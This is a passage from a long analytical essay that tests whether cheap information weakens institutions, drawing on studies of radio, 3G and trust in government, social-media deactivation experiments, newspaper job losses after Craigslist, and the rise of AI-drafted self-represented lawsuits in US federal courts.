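The scarcity of frequencies only partly determined who could speak on the radio. Britain had one broadcaster and the United States had about 600 stations, though the same physics applied to both. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1959 that the American government did not need to choose broadcasters, because it could have sold rights to frequencies as it sells land. The priest Charles Coughlin reached tens of millions of people after one of the largest networks had dropped him. When American regulators refused in 1930 to renew the licence of John Brinkley, a Kansas doctor who advertised goat-gland transplants as a cure for impotence, he moved to a powerful transmitter just across the Mexican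 border. Control over who could broadcast depended on law and on the cooperation of station owners and neighbouring countries, as well as on physics. Governments can also impose such control without scarcity, as those that censor the internet do.

The reply therefore saves the theory only by narrowing it. Radio would normally count as an information-technology shock, so excluding it means claiming that only cheaper production or wider access to publishing matters. Rosa's argument about acceleration and Kern's claim about the telegraph in July 1914 then lose most of their support from communications technology. The narrower theory also explains little about the collapse of German democracy, the worst political failure of the period, even though millions of Germans owned radios by then.

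The narrower theory at least makes a prediction that could prove false. A new medium should weaken governments where almost anyone can publish and the state does not filter what people read, and it should weaken them much less where the state does filter. Without such a prediction, narrowing the theory after an awkward case would look like a way to avoid the evidence.

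## Mobile internet and trust in government since 2008

Mobile internet allows a fairly good test of the narrower theory that the history of radio doesn't rule out, because it spread quickly and governments restricted it to very different degrees. The world had about 4 mobile broadband subscriptions per 100 people in 2007 and about 70 in 2018. Some governments blocked sites and apps, while many let their citizens read almost anything.

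The best-known account of why this should matter is *The Revolt of the Public* (2014), by the former CIA analyst Martin Gurri. In 2018 he added a chapter on Donald Trump's election and Brexit.

### Gurri's argument

Gurri studied foreign media at the CIA, which was simple when there was little to read. If the president wanted to know how people in France viewed his policies, an analyst could consult two newspapers.

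Gurri argues that news sources had authority because they were scarce. American viewers in the 1970s accepted Walter Cronkite's half-hour news broadcast as a fair picture of the world partly because the other two networks reported the same stories, so viewers could not see what was left out. As more sources appeared, each one lost authority. This change began with television rather than the internet. A resident of Cairo had two state channels in the 1980s and more than 400 stations by the 2000s. Once people can find endless evidence on both sides of a question, they suspect that any official judgment rests on a selective reading of it.

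Abundant information also exposes failure. Governments, newspapers and universities always made mistakes, but for most of the twentieth century they largely controlled the stories people heard about them. In *How Elite Institutions Lost Their Legitimacy*, a conversation with the economist Arnold Kling, Gurri says that the public can now see the errors and contradictions that officials once hid. Kling compares institutions to boats built for the Mississippi and caught in an Atlantic storm.

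Finally, Gurri thinks the public can reject governments but cannot replace them. By "the public" he means whoever cares about a particular issue, an idea he takes from the journalist Walter Lippmann. Networks bring such people together quickly, but they often agree only on what they oppose. He counted at least 30 revolts in 2019, many of which had no leaders or programme that a government could negotiate with. He fears that elites and the public will wear down liberal democracy by rejecting each other.

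In *Twitter and Tear Gas* (2017), the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci suggested a reason for this weakness. Protesters once needed months of meetings to fill a square, and those meetings also built an organisation that could bargain or change tactics. A movement that fills a square in a few days by phone has not built such an organisation.

Gurri describes a loss of gatekeeping rather than overload, since nobody in his account has to judge more submissions. He also does not endorse the strong form of the mismatch theory. He told The Intercept that outside the Middle East there had been no "true existential crisis of the system", and that voters could replace the current elites peacefully.

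### Weak points in the argument

Gurri supports the idea of a sudden flood of information with an estimate from researchers at Berkeley. He reads it as showing that people produced more information in 2001 than in all earlier history, and that the total doubled again in 2002 with about 23 exabytes of new information. But the Berkeley team put the growth of newly stored information at about 30 percent a year. Telephone calls, few of which embarrass a government, seem to account for most of the 23 exabytes.

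He also mentions causes that have little to do with information. He thinks people now want politics to give their lives the meaning that religion and family once did, and that candidates have to promise the impossible to get elected. Failed wars and the 2008 financial crisis gave people more reasons to be angry. All of this could disillusion voters even if smartphones didn't exist, and American trust in government began to fall in the 1960s.

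Gurri argues mostly from countries that had revolts, so his examples cannot show how often the same technology arrived and little happened. In *The Net Delusion* (2011), the writer Evgeny Morozov criticised the belief that the internet favours citizens over states. Governments can also use it for propaganda and surveillance.

Gurri, by contrast, wrote that the networked citizen poses an "existential challenge to the legitimacy of every government he encounters," a claim that can be tested because it covers all governments.

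### 3G and confidence in government

3G, the third generation of mobile networks, was the first to let people browse the web freely and share videos from a phone. *3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya, 2019) combined maps of 3G coverage with Gallup polls of 840,537 people in 2,232 regions of 116 countries from 2008 to 2017. Gallup asked people whether they had confidence in the national government, the courts and the honesty of elections, and whether corruption was widespread in government.

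3G reached some regions years before others. Because companies tended to build networks in richer places first, Guriev and colleagues compared how confidence in government changed within each region, rather than comparing levels of confidence between regions.

In the average region, the share of people with 3G coverage rose by 39 percentage points over the decade. This reduced confidence in the national government by 2.5 points, or only about one person in forty, from an average of 51 percent. Among rural residents, confidence fell by 3.5 points. The share of people who thought corruption was widespread rose by 1.4 points, from an average of 77 percent. The spread of 3G lowered a combined measure of government approval about as much as a 2.2-point rise in national unemployment did.

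Several checks support the view that mobile internet lowered approval of government. In 452 regions, mobile internet coverage jumped by more than 50 percentage points in a single year, and approval fell just after the jump but not before it. The older 2G networks, which carried calls and texts, did not reduce approval and may have raised it slightly. Confidence in the local police did not change either, which makes sense because people can judge the police without the internet.

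Guriev and colleagues also used regional differences in lightning to estimate the effect of 3G, since lightning damages phone equipment and slows the building of networks, especially in poorer countries. Approval of government fell more in regions where less lightning let 3G spread faster. These estimates were about two and a half times as large as their other estimates for the same poorer countries, perhaps because 3G has a bigger effect on people who had few other sources of news.

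By the paper's own calculation, the check for earlier trends would reliably detect only a yearly decline of more than about half the size of the estimated effect, so it could have missed a slower decline that was already under way. Even so, the polls support the timing prediction better than the printing data do, because they cover the same regions before and after the technology arrived.

### Censors and honest governments

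3G had no measurable effect on approval in countries that censored the internet, although it brought more people online there too. 3G lowered approval most where the internet was free but the government controlled the press and television. This is what the narrower theory predicted, and it supports Morozov against Gurri, since some governments evidently can protect themselves. But people in censored countries may be wary of telling pollsters that they distrust the government, which would hide part of the effect.

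The effect of 3G on government approval varied with corruption. Guriev and colleagues ranked 104 countries by how much of the Economist Intelligence Unit's reports on them dealt with corruption, then divided them into 13 groups of eight. In the least corrupt group, which included Denmark, Japan, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, 3G increased approval. In the other groups it generally reduced approval, though some of the estimates were imprecise. Adding the next five countries to the least corrupt group left the effect positive, but adding the United States as well reduced it to zero.

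Under the narrower theory, the Danish government should also have lost support, because anyone in Denmark can publish online and the state does not filter what Danes read. Its support rose instead, probably because Danes could now compare it with other governments or because what they learned about it was better than they had expected. An uncensored internet seems to reduce support for a government mainly when there is something to expose.

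Other research also finds that the effects depend on the political system. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* (Lorenz-Spreen, Oswald and colleagues, 2022) covers 496 articles, only 24 of which used methods that can support causal claims. In both the causal and the correlational evidence, greater use of digital media generally went with lower trust in institutions, more political participation and more polarisation. Benefits such as participation and political knowledge appeared most often in emerging democracies in South America, Africa and South Asia, while harms such as populism and polarisation appeared mostly in Europe and the United States.

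They did not label a fall in trust under an authoritarian government as good or bad. Falling trust may be a warning in an established democracy, but under a dictatorship it may be a necessary step towards a freer system.

The review counts findings without weighing the size of the effects, and some of the favourable findings seem less reliable than others. On outcomes that usually help democracy, favourable findings outnumbered unfavourable ones by 103 to 33 in studies that did not share their data, but by only 19 to 14 in studies that did. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues also found no causal studies of participation in the authoritarian states of Africa and the Middle East, where Gurri found his most dramatic examples.

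### Paying people to leave social media

Researchers can test whether social media itself changes political attitudes by paying a randomly chosen group to stay off a platform and comparing them with people who keep using it. Chicago Policy Review's *Are We Better Off with Less Social Media?* describes an early experiment in which economists recruited 2,743 Facebook users before the American midterm elections of 2018. Those who left for a month knew less about the news but held less polarised views on policy.

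A much larger experiment two years later found almost no effect on polarisation. *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) studied 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. The researchers offered about a quarter of them $150 to leave for the six weeks before the presidential election, and the rest $25 to leave for one week. Leaving also had almost no effect on turnout or whether people saw the election as legitimate. It reduced political activity, mainly online. People who left Facebook knew less about general news, though they may also have believed fewer false stories.

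The effect on mood was small too. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026) found that leaving Facebook improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations, enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. Leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being*, a French experiment during the 2022 presidential election, also found that leaving made people feel better. It made them know less about politics and had no overall effect on polarisation.

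These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that platforms quickly turn their users against the system, but they do not contradict the 3G study. Leaving Facebook for a few weeks does not make a person forget a scandal, and friends who stay online can still pass on the news. Allcott and colleagues warn that closing a platform to everyone could have different effects. Their volunteers were also unusual, since only about one in 200 of the 10.6 million Facebook users Meta invited agreed to take part and was willing to leave. Meta restored the accounts the day after the vote, so participants could follow the "Stop the Steal" campaign against the result.

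These experiments took place in only two countries, both rich democracies, and social media may have different effects elsewhere. In *Testing the Casual Impact of Social Media Reduction Around the Globe*, Rathje, Ašimović and colleagues (2025) planned a similar experiment with more than 8,000 people in 23 countries, collecting data through 2026. They will compare rich countries with poor ones and strong democracies with weak ones. But their main outcomes are news knowledge, online hostility, attitudes to other groups and well-being, so the results will provide only indirect evidence about confidence in government.

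Public opinion of social media is more negative than the experimental findings. In a Pew Research Center survey, 64 percent of Americans said social media was harming their democracy (Fagan 2026, *Americans Are Negative About Social Media's Impact on Democracy*). People in many other countries had also become more negative. But most people surveyed for the companion report, Fagan's *Across the Globe, People Increasingly Say Social Media Is Harming Democracy*, said that social media informs the public and gives it a voice in politics, and that it also manipulates and divides the public.

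### Is falling trust a form of accountability?

A defender of the internet can object that trust has fallen because people now judge their governments more accurately, as in the earlier example of an agency whose mistakes became visible.

The 3G study strongly supports this objection. Guriev and colleagues checked whether people noticed when analysts reported more corruption in their country. In regions with full 3G coverage, a typical rise in reported corruption lowered the share of people who thought the government was clean by 2.9 percentage points. In regions without 3G, the drop was 0.4 points, too small to distinguish from zero. The study found a similar pattern with the Panama Papers, a 2016 leak of 11.5 million documents about offshore companies. The more companies a country had in the leak relative to its population, the more 3G increased the belief that its government was corrupt.

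But accurate news does not fully explain why approval fell on average. If people had judged their governments roughly correctly before 3G, and the news online was a fair sample, good surprises should have roughly balanced bad ones. So either people had thought too well of their governments, perhaps because friendly media had protected those governments, or online news leans towards scandal and readers do not allow for it. Guriev and colleagues found evidence for the first explanation but lacked the data to test how much false news contributed. Their examples of false news include stories that Jair Bolsonaro's campaign spread on WhatsApp before Brazil's 2018 election.

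Garrett (2026), in *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions*, followed two large groups of Americans, one through the 2020 election and one through the COVID-19 pandemic. Using Facebook, Twitter, YouTube or Instagram was not linked to a significant decline in their ability to tell true claims from false ones. This finding may not hold for other platforms and countries, such as WhatsApp in Brazil.

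Voters' choices in Europe also fit the accountability story imperfectly. Guriev and colleagues studied 102 parliamentary elections in 33 European democracies. Over the decade, 3G coverage in the average European region rose from 37 to 90 percent of the population, with these estimated effects on the vote:

| Party | Change in vote share |
|---|---|
| Governing party | −4.7 points |
| Right-wing populists | +4.6 points |
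| Left-wing populists | +3.6 points |
| Other opposition parties | no clear change |

Only populists gained, although voters who simply wanted more honest government might have turned to any opposition party, including the Greens. Populists also lost votes once in office. This pattern looks more like Gurri's restless public than like citizens carefully replacing bad officials with better ones. However, these shifts happened through elections, and losing votes does not mean losing the power to govern.

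A government must be able to pass budgets, collect taxes and persuade people to follow rules. It can lose trust it never deserved and keep these abilities, or even govern better because officials expect to be caught. The 3G study did not measure these abilities. There are some hints of damage elsewhere. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues cite studies that linked digital media use to lower trust in vaccines during the pandemic, which makes a health ministry's work harder. Votes for new parties can also make coalitions harder to form, as in Spain, which held four general elections between December 2015 and November 2019. But nobody has shown how much of Spain's deadlock came from mobile internet rather than from the financial crisis or the dispute over Catalonia.

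Exposure holds officials accountable only if somebody can act on it. *Social Media Can Suppress or Fuel Misinformation at Its Source* (2025) compared the official economic figures of 292 Chinese city governments from 2011 to 2019 with estimates from satellite images of lights at night. Social media curbed or encouraged inflated figures depending on how engaged residents were, as measured by their lawsuits against officials and comments on government message boards.

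### More protest, but more instability?

The best evidence that phones lead to protest comes from older 2G networks in Africa. Manacorda and Tesei (2020), in *Liberation Technology*, matched maps of phone coverage with records of protests across the continent from 1998 to 2012. They compared small areas within the same country and used lightning to isolate the effect of coverage, as Guriev and colleagues later did.

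Phones increased protest only when the economy was doing badly. *Liberation Technology*, a summary of the research in Microeconomic Insights, reports that when economic growth fell by about 4 percentage points, protests per person rose by 8 to 23 percent more in areas with full mobile coverage than in areas with none, depending on the source of the protest data. The effect was stronger in cities, in places with a history of conflict and in countries that were not democracies. Phones seem to have helped about equally by spreading information and by letting people coordinate.

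Journalists may have heard about more of the protests in places with phones, which would inflate the protest counts. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because surveys that asked Africans whether they had protested gave very similar results.

The 2G results fit poorly with the escalation prediction, because 2G did not reduce approval of government. It helped people who already had a grievance find one another, much as Martin Shubik imagined in 1971. Guriev and colleagues note that a small, motivated minority can organise a protest while most people's opinion of the government stays the same. They also cite research finding that the Russian social network VK increased both protests and support for the government.

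Most of this research measures protest rather than social instability. Peaceful marches are an ordinary part of politics, so counts that combine them with riots cannot show whether a society is breaking down. Losing trust in the authorities does not necessarily lead to violence. *The influence of Political trust on the acceptance of Violence* (2025), a paper on Chile, discusses earlier research on unfair treatment by the authorities. After allowing for how legitimate people thought the authorities were, unfair treatment led directly only to peaceful action such as petitions. However, the paper also suggests that low trust may make violent tactics easier to adopt.

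The Arab uprisings of 2011 are Gurri's strongest case. In December 2010 a Tunisian street vendor, Mohamed Bouazizi, set himself on fire, and phone videos of the protests that followed reached the whole region. Another Tunisian vendor, Abdesslem Trimech, had done the same a few months earlier with little political effect, presumably because nobody filmed it. But the outcomes of the uprisings depended heavily on armies, oil money and foreign governments. Libya and Yemen, where well under a fifth of people used the internet in 2010, fell into civil war. In Bahrain, where more than half did, the monarchy survived with the help of Saudi troops.

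Networked movements may also be worse at bringing governments down than their size suggests. The political scientist Erica Chenoweth found that about 65 percent of nonviolent revolutionary campaigns succeeded in the 1990s, but only about a third have since 2010, even as they became more common. She partly blames a reliance on large street demonstrations that organisers can arrange online with little preparation. This fits Gurri's view that the public struggles to turn rejection into power, but it also means protest can become more frequent while most governments stay in place.

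Nepal comes closer than most cases to the full chain. In September 2025 many young Nepalis were sharing posts about the luxurious lives of politicians' children. The government then blocked 26 social media platforms that had not registered with it. Police killed at least 19 people when protests broke out a few days later. The next day the prime minister resigned, and crowds burned the parliament and the Supreme Court, destroying thousands of case files. More than 70 people died in all. Social media had made officials' privileges visible, and the unrest badly damaged the state's ability to function. But the immediate triggers were the ban and the shootings, which were decisions rather than signs of an overwhelmed institution.

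Thousands of the protesters also debated on Discord, a chat platform popular with gamers, and backed a former chief justice, Sushila Karki, as interim leader. Gurri thought such crowds could not do this. Karki took office within days and called elections for March 2026.

A proper test of the escalation prediction would follow the same regions from the arrival of mobile internet, through any fall in confidence, to any rise in violence. Guriev and colleagues linked 3G mobile internet to lower confidence in government, while Manacorda and Tesei linked 2G phone networks to protest. But 2G produced protest without the loss of confidence that was supposed to cause it.

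## Newspapers in the online news market

Gurri argues that newspapers, like other gatekeepers, lost authority once anyone could publish. Employment at American newspapers fell by three-quarters, from 365,460 jobs in 2005 to about 91,500 in 2024, according to federal figures in the Courier-Herald.

One explanation is that reporters, who once had most of a day to check a story, now have to publish almost at once, so perhaps their work got worse and readers left. The other is that the internet gave advertisers cheaper ways to reach people, and publishers could no longer afford as many reporters.

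### How advertising paid for reporting

Djourelova, Durante and Martin (2021), in *The Impact of Online Competition on Local Newspapers*, report that American newspapers earned $49 billion from advertisers and $11 billion from readers in 2000. Classified ads, the short notices for jobs, flats and used cars, supplied 40 percent of the advertising money. That is nearly $20 billion, far more than readers paid.

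Someone advertising a car in a newspaper wanted to reach local people and did not care whether the paper covered the city council. Readers bought the paper for the sport, weather and crossword as well as the news. In many towns only one daily reached most local people, so it could charge advertisers high prices and spend some of the profit on reporting that few people would have bought separately. Taxpayers who never read the paper could still benefit if a reporter's presence discouraged officials from wasting money.

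The internet broke up this bundle, because other websites could offer the ads, scores and forecasts without paying for any reporters. The Pew Research Center's estimates for 2022 show where the money went:

| Revenue of US newspapers | 2000 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| From advertisers | $49 billion | $9.8 billion |
| From readers | $11 billion | $11.6 billion |

Consumer prices rose by about 70 percent over the period, so readers' payments lost more than a third of their value. Even so, advertising accounts for most of the loss.

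### From one deadline a day to continuous publishing

A reporter on a morning paper who heard about a scandal at 10 a.m. usually had until the evening to telephone the people involved, find documents and answer an editor's questions. Rival papers could not print the story before the next morning either, so the reporter could spend an extra hour checking it with little risk that a rival would publish first. Online, a rival can publish in the time it takes to make one phone call. An editor can also correct an online story within minutes, whereas a mistake in a morning paper can't be corrected in print until the next day.

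*The Production of Information in an Online World* (Julia Cagé, Nicolas Hervé and Marie-Luce Viaud, 2020) traced every story that French news sites published in 2013 and found that another outlet reproduced a quarter of them in under four minutes. Such fast copying reduces the reward for finding a story first but doesn't remove it, because outlets that produced more original material tended to attract more readers.

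Journalists also made hasty mistakes long before the web. In November 1918 the United Press news agency cabled that the First World War had ended, four days too early, and crowds celebrated in New York. The Chicago Tribune printed its "Dewey Defeats Truman" front page in 1948 because a printers' strike had forced it to go to press hours earlier than usual.

### What Craigslist did to local newspapers

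To separate the effects of faster publishing from those of lost advertising revenue, a researcher needs something that took advertising away from newspapers without changing how quickly they published. Craigslist, a website for classified ads, comes close. Craig Newmark started it in San Francisco in 1995 and did not expand beyond the Bay Area until 2000. It served 115 places by 2005 and 331 by 2008. Most ads were free, and the site carried no news.

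Djourelova, Durante and Martin (2025) studied the arrival of Craigslist. The figures here come from the 2021 draft of their paper. They compared newspapers in counties that had a local Craigslist site with newspapers in counties that did not yet have one, before and after each site opened. They controlled for population and the quality of local internet connections to separate the effect of Craigslist from other effects of the internet. With these controls, the characteristics of local newspapers did not predict when Craigslist arrived. This is plausible, since Craigslist's founder, Craig Newmark, showed little interest in maximising profit and had no obvious reason to target weak papers.

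After Craigslist arrived, the average newspaper cut about 1.2 newsroom and management jobs, or 6 percent. Papers that already had a classified ads manager, a sign that they relied on those ads, cut 14 percent. This difference is the best evidence that lost advertising caused the cuts, because a general effect of the internet should have hurt both kinds of paper similarly.

The number of pages did not change significantly, so the remaining staff probably had more work each. A paper that loses 14 percent of its staff but fills the same number of pages has 14 percent fewer staff hours per page, so reporters can have too little time to check stories even if their deadlines stay the same.

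Politics editors bore a disproportionate share of the editorial cuts. Across more than 800 newspapers, mentions of local members of Congress and candidates fell by about 30 percent, while mentions of national party leaders did not fall. Coverage of sport, entertainment and crime also held up.

Readership then fell, and people who were likely to be interested in news accounted for the whole decline, which suggests that they missed the coverage rather than the ads. They do not seem to have moved to other news sources, since Djourelova and colleagues found no increase in visits to popular national news sites and no switch to national papers, radio or television.

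Turnout in presidential and House elections did not change, but fewer voters chose candidates from different parties on the same day. In the 2023 version of the study, Djourelova and colleagues also found that ideologically extreme candidates entered congressional races more often and did better in them. Voters who know little about their local candidates probably rely more on the party label, which makes it harder for a moderate to stand out.

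Craigslist did not significantly reduce the number of newspapers, and a 6 percent cut is small beside the three-quarters of jobs lost since 2005. But the study measures the damage from Craigslist alone. Specialist sites for jobs, cars and houses took other classified ads, and Google and Facebook took much of the display advertising. Because these sites operated nearly everywhere at once, researchers cannot compare places with and without them in the same way. Craigslist also benefited buyers of classified ads, saving them $5 billion between 2000 and 2007, according to a 2014 estimate by Robert Seamans and Feng Zhu.

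### What happened after newspapers closed

In *Financing Dies in Darkness?* (2020), Pengjie Gao, Chang Lee and Dermot Murphy tested whether local governments pay more to borrow once they lose a newspaper's scrutiny. They compared counties that lost a newspaper with neighbouring counties that had similar economies and populations. Municipal borrowing costs rose by 5 to 11 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) after a closure. On a $65 million ten-year bond, ten basis points come to $65,000 a year, or $650,000 in all.

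Gao, Lee and Murphy argue that lenders charge local governments more after a newspaper closes because they expect less scrutiny of how officials spend the money. Government wages and deficits also rose after closures, which supports this explanation. But newspapers tend to close in places that are already declining, and lenders charge such places more anyway. The comparison with neighbouring counties makes a purely economic explanation less likely but cannot rule it out, because it depends on how well the counties match.

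Rebuild Local News estimates that the shortage of local news adds $1.1 billion a year to borrowing costs. The coalition campaigns for public support of local journalism, so it has an interest in a high estimate.

Sam Schulhofer-Wohl and Miguel Garrido studied the Kentucky suburbs where the Cincinnati Post had been the main paper until it closed at the end of 2007. They found that fewer people then ran for local office, incumbents became more likely to win, and turnout fell, though they warned that these estimates were imprecise. Djourelova and colleagues saw no change in turnout, but they studied national elections, which people can follow without a local paper. Joshua Darr, Matthew Hitt and Johanna Dunaway found slightly less split-ticket voting after newspaper closures, which agrees with the Craigslist result.

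### Closures, jobs and readers now

According to the Medill Local News Initiative's *Land of Lincoln, Land of Loss* (2026), 170 American newspapers closed between July 2025 and August 2026. About 5,400 remain, 40 percent fewer than in 2004. There are now 238 "news desert" counties, which have no locally based source of news, 26 more than a year earlier and up from about 150 twenty years ago. Entrepreneurs also started 75 local news outlets over the past year, most of them online.

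The number of journalists has fallen further than the number of papers. According to Fortune (2025), newspapers employed 71 percent of American journalists two decades ago but 29 percent by 2025, or about 12,000 of nearly 42,000. Payday Report's *80% of Journalism Jobs Disappeared in Last 20 Years* cites an index that also covers journalists outside newspapers. The index shows 7.8 full-time local journalists for every 100,000 residents in the United States, down from about 40.

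Some newspapers survive with hardly any reporters. The Southern Illinoisan once had 14 reporters and now has two full-time and one part-time (Spinner, 2026, *The Costs of the Newsroom Without the Room*). It covers an area the size of Massachusetts and New Jersey combined.

Medill attributes the latest closures mostly to financial pressures. Analysts expect newspaper revenue to fall about 5 percent in 2026, and the price of newsprint rose nearly 18 percent in a year. Some owners retired and could not find a buyer. Ownership also seems to matter, since the chains McClatchy, Lee Enterprises and USA Today Co. all made severe cuts in late summer.

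Traffic to local newspapers' websites has also halved, according to Editor and Publisher's *Medill releases 2026 State of Local News Report* (2026). AI summaries at the top of search results may explain part of this. Pew tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 and found that they clicked on an ordinary result in 8 percent of searches with an AI summary and 15 percent of searches without one. Searches that trigger a summary may differ in other ways, so the summaries may not have caused the whole gap. If they did cause most of it, newspapers are losing online advertising and potential subscribers much as they lost classified ads, because another company now meets the reader's need for free.

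The Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2025* surveyed nearly 100,000 people in 48 countries and territories. Forty percent trusted most news most of the time, a share unchanged for three years. Seven percent of respondents, and 15 percent of those under 25, used AI chatbots for news each week. Forty percent said they sometimes or often avoided the news, up from 29 percent in 2017. Of those who avoided it, 39 percent said the news lowered their mood and 31 percent said the amount of news wore them out. This is some evidence that cheap information overwhelms readers, but it does not show that newsrooms are overwhelmed.

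### Did faster publishing make news worse?

In *Velocity Is the New Authority. Here's Why* (2026), the technology writer Om Malik argues that platforms such as YouTube promote whatever spreads quickly, so a phone review published on launch day reaches many more people than a better one published two months later. Writers learn that they gain more from being first than from being right. The incentive is real, but Malik gives no data on accuracy.

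Reliable measurements of newspaper accuracy are scarce. In 1936 the journalism professor Mitchell Charnley asked people who appeared in newspaper stories to check them, and they found errors in nearly half. Scott Maier did the same with 14 American dailies in the early 2000s and found errors in 61 percent of local news and feature stories. Most of those papers still worked to a daily print deadline, so the increase is not good evidence that faster publishing causes errors. Newspapers made many mistakes even when they had hours to check. Testing the effect of speed would require following the same papers as they moved to continuous publishing, which neither survey did.

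Gallup found that 72 percent of Americans had a great deal or a fair amount of trust in the mass media in 1976, 53 percent in 1997 and 28 percent in 2025. So 19 points of the 44-point decline had happened by 1997, when few papers were publishing around the clock. Continuous publishing could have caused some of the later decline, but so could partisan attacks on the press or partisan media.

Comparing countries also weakens the case that constant online news causes distrust. In the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey, 67 percent of Finns trusted most news, compared with 22 percent of Greeks, although both countries have news websites that publish all day. Nor were the papers that closed especially distrusted. Nearly two-thirds of Americans have at least some trust in local news, more than in major newspapers or national television, according to Editor and Publisher's *Local news leads in trust,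 but Americans remain skeptical of journalists' motives* (2026).

Most surviving American papers are weeklies, which have days to check a story before printing it. If speed were the main problem, we would expect weeklies to be fairly safe, but most recent closures have been of small papers.

### How subscription papers fared

The New York Times began charging frequent online readers in March 2011 and had more than 12 million subscribers by late 2025. It publishes around the clock, so it did not need to slow down to recover, but it did need a new bundle of reporting, games, recipes and sports coverage.

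Few local papers can copy the success of national papers in selling online subscriptions. When three local American newspapers introduced paywalls, visits to their websites fell by 51 percent, according to a 2013 study by Lesley Chiou and Catherine Tucker. Fewer than one in five Americans pay for news, and a reader who already subscribes to a national paper may not want a second subscription.

Subscribers can also leave over decisions unrelated to speed or advertising. NPR reported that The Washington Post lost more than 200,000 digital subscribers in October 2024 after its owner, Jeff Bezos, stopped it from endorsing a presidential candidate.

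### Lost revenue and the four predictions

Lost advertising explains most of the decline in newspaper jobs. Speed may have made some reporting worse, but nobody has measured by how much. The dates and the country comparisons suggest that speed was a secondary cause.

This does not entirely rule out the mismatch theory, which is about the cost of information as well as its speed. Publishers depended on local advertising being scarce and expensive, and Craigslist made it nearly free. That is an institutional mismatch on a broad definition, but the damage came through lost income, which is not one of the four mechanisms the theory usually relies on.

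The timing prediction fits the evidence well on the revenue reading. Newsrooms shrank as Craigslist reached each county, and they shrank most where papers relied on classified ads. There is no comparable evidence for the speed reading. The exposure prediction does poorly on either reading, because newspapers have no duty to respond to what people send them, yet they have probably declined more than most courts, which do have that duty.

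If the problem is lost revenue, new income should repair a newsroom, as it did at the Times. Governments are also trying to provide such income. Vermont's governor has signed an order giving local news priority in state advertising, according to Rebuild Local News, though it would take years to see whether such schemes bring reporters back. If the problem is speed, papers that slowed down should recover, but the slow weeklies give little reason to expect this.

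As for the escalation prediction, weaker newspapers seem to have made local government more expensive and voting more partisan. None of these studies measured unrest, and turnout for national elections in the affected counties stayed at its usual rate.

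## Courts and AI-drafted lawsuits

A court has to deal with every lawsuit it receives. Anyone who pays the $405 fee, or shows that they can't afford it, can start a civil case in an American federal court. If they have no lawyer, the judge must read their papers charitably and overlook technical mistakes, which often takes longer than reading a lawyer's work.

Congress sets the number of federal trial judges and last expanded it substantially in 1990. In December 2024 President Joe Biden vetoed a bill that would have added 66 judgeships. Courts can hire clerks and pass work to magistrate judges, whose number Congress does not set, but they depend on Congress for the money to pay both.

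The effort of drafting used to limit the number of lawsuits. A federal complaint has to explain why the court may hear the case and give enough facts to make the claim plausible, which is hard for someone with no legal training. A chatbot can now write a passable one in minutes, so courts have lost much of this limit on filings. Courts also have to accept and respond to filings with nearly fixed capacity, which makes them the clearest test of the exposure prediction.

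Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, contrast the courts with Clarkesworld, a science fiction magazine. In February 2023 the magazine received about five times its usual number of submissions, which its editor blamed on AI, and it temporarily stopped accepting new ones. Federal courts cannot suspend new filings in this way.

### The rise in cases without a lawyer

Shah and Levy used records of more than 4.5 million federal civil cases filed since late 2004. They left out prisoners' cases and mass litigation, such as thousands of claims over one faulty product. For almost twenty years, people without a lawyer accounted for about 11 percent of the remaining cases. The share then rose to 16.8 percent:

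| Fiscal year (ends 30 September) | Cases with a self-represented party | Share of all cases |
|---|---|---|
| Average, 2005 to 2022 | 23,210 | about 11% |
| 2023 | 27,370 | 11.4% |
| 2024 | 31,478 | 14.5% |
| 2025 | 41,490 | 16.8% |

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and its much more capable GPT-4 model in March 2023. The 2025 figure is 18,280 cases above the old average, or about 27 more a year for each of the 677 authorised district judgeships. The number of cases with lawyers on both sides did not fall, so people do not seem to have dismissed their lawyers in large numbers.

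Nearly all the growth in self-representation came from plaintiffs. The number of self-represented plaintiffs roughly doubled, from an average of 19,705 a year between 2015 and 2022 to 39,167 in 2025, while the number of self-represented defendants fell slightly.

Shah and Levy also sorted 86 categories of lawsuit by how often people had brought them without a lawyer before 2022. The share brought without a lawyer later rose sharply in the "simple" half, which includes civil rights, foreclosure and employment discrimination cases, but barely moved in the "complex" half, which includes patents, product liability and insurance. Writing the complaint is a large part of the work in many simple cases, and the courts publish templates for some of them. A patent case also needs technical experts and months of argument, which a chatbot user cannot easily supply.

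In all but six states, the number of self-represented cases in 2025 was higher than in any year from 2005 to 2022. This makes a local cause unlikely. However, the timing prediction can't be tested properly, because everyone with an internet connection got access to the same chatbots at about the same time, leaving no late-adopting states to compare with early ones. Shah and Levy warn that their study is descriptive for this reason. They show that filings rose after a long steady period, and they think this is hard to explain without AI, but they do not claim to have shown that AI caused it.

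Vermont offers the most direct evidence that cheap drafting mattered. Self-represented cases there rose from about 45 a year to 1,121 in 2024. Nearly all the additional cases came from immigrants who had waited a long time, sometimes two years or more, for a decision on an application and asked the court to order the immigration agency to decide. Online guides explained how to make this request, and one widely read post recommended drafting it with Microsoft's Copilot, paying a lawyer $150 to polish it and filing in Vermont, whose small court had a reputation for speed. Removing Vermont from the data hardly changes the national trend.

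### More filings in each case

A docket is a court's log of everything that happens in a case, including motions, responses, orders and hearings. Shah and Levy matched 46 million docket entries to their cases in the 54 of 94 federal districts with complete records, then counted the entries from each case's first 180 days. By spring 2025, self-represented cases were producing 158 percent more of these early entries per court than before AI.

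This increase reflects both more entries per case and more cases. The average self-represented case had 23.3 early entries, up 38 percent from 16.9, so the number of such cases in these courts must have grown by nearly 90 percent (1.38 × 1.87 ≈ 2.58). In the terms used earlier, this is both quantitative and qualitative flooding.

A Minnesota man sued his ex-wife, her lawyer and a judge in a handwritten complaint, which the court dismissed in less than a month. According to TechSpot, he came back three months later with a typed complaint and 50 additional filings, prepared with help from ChatGPT and Claude.

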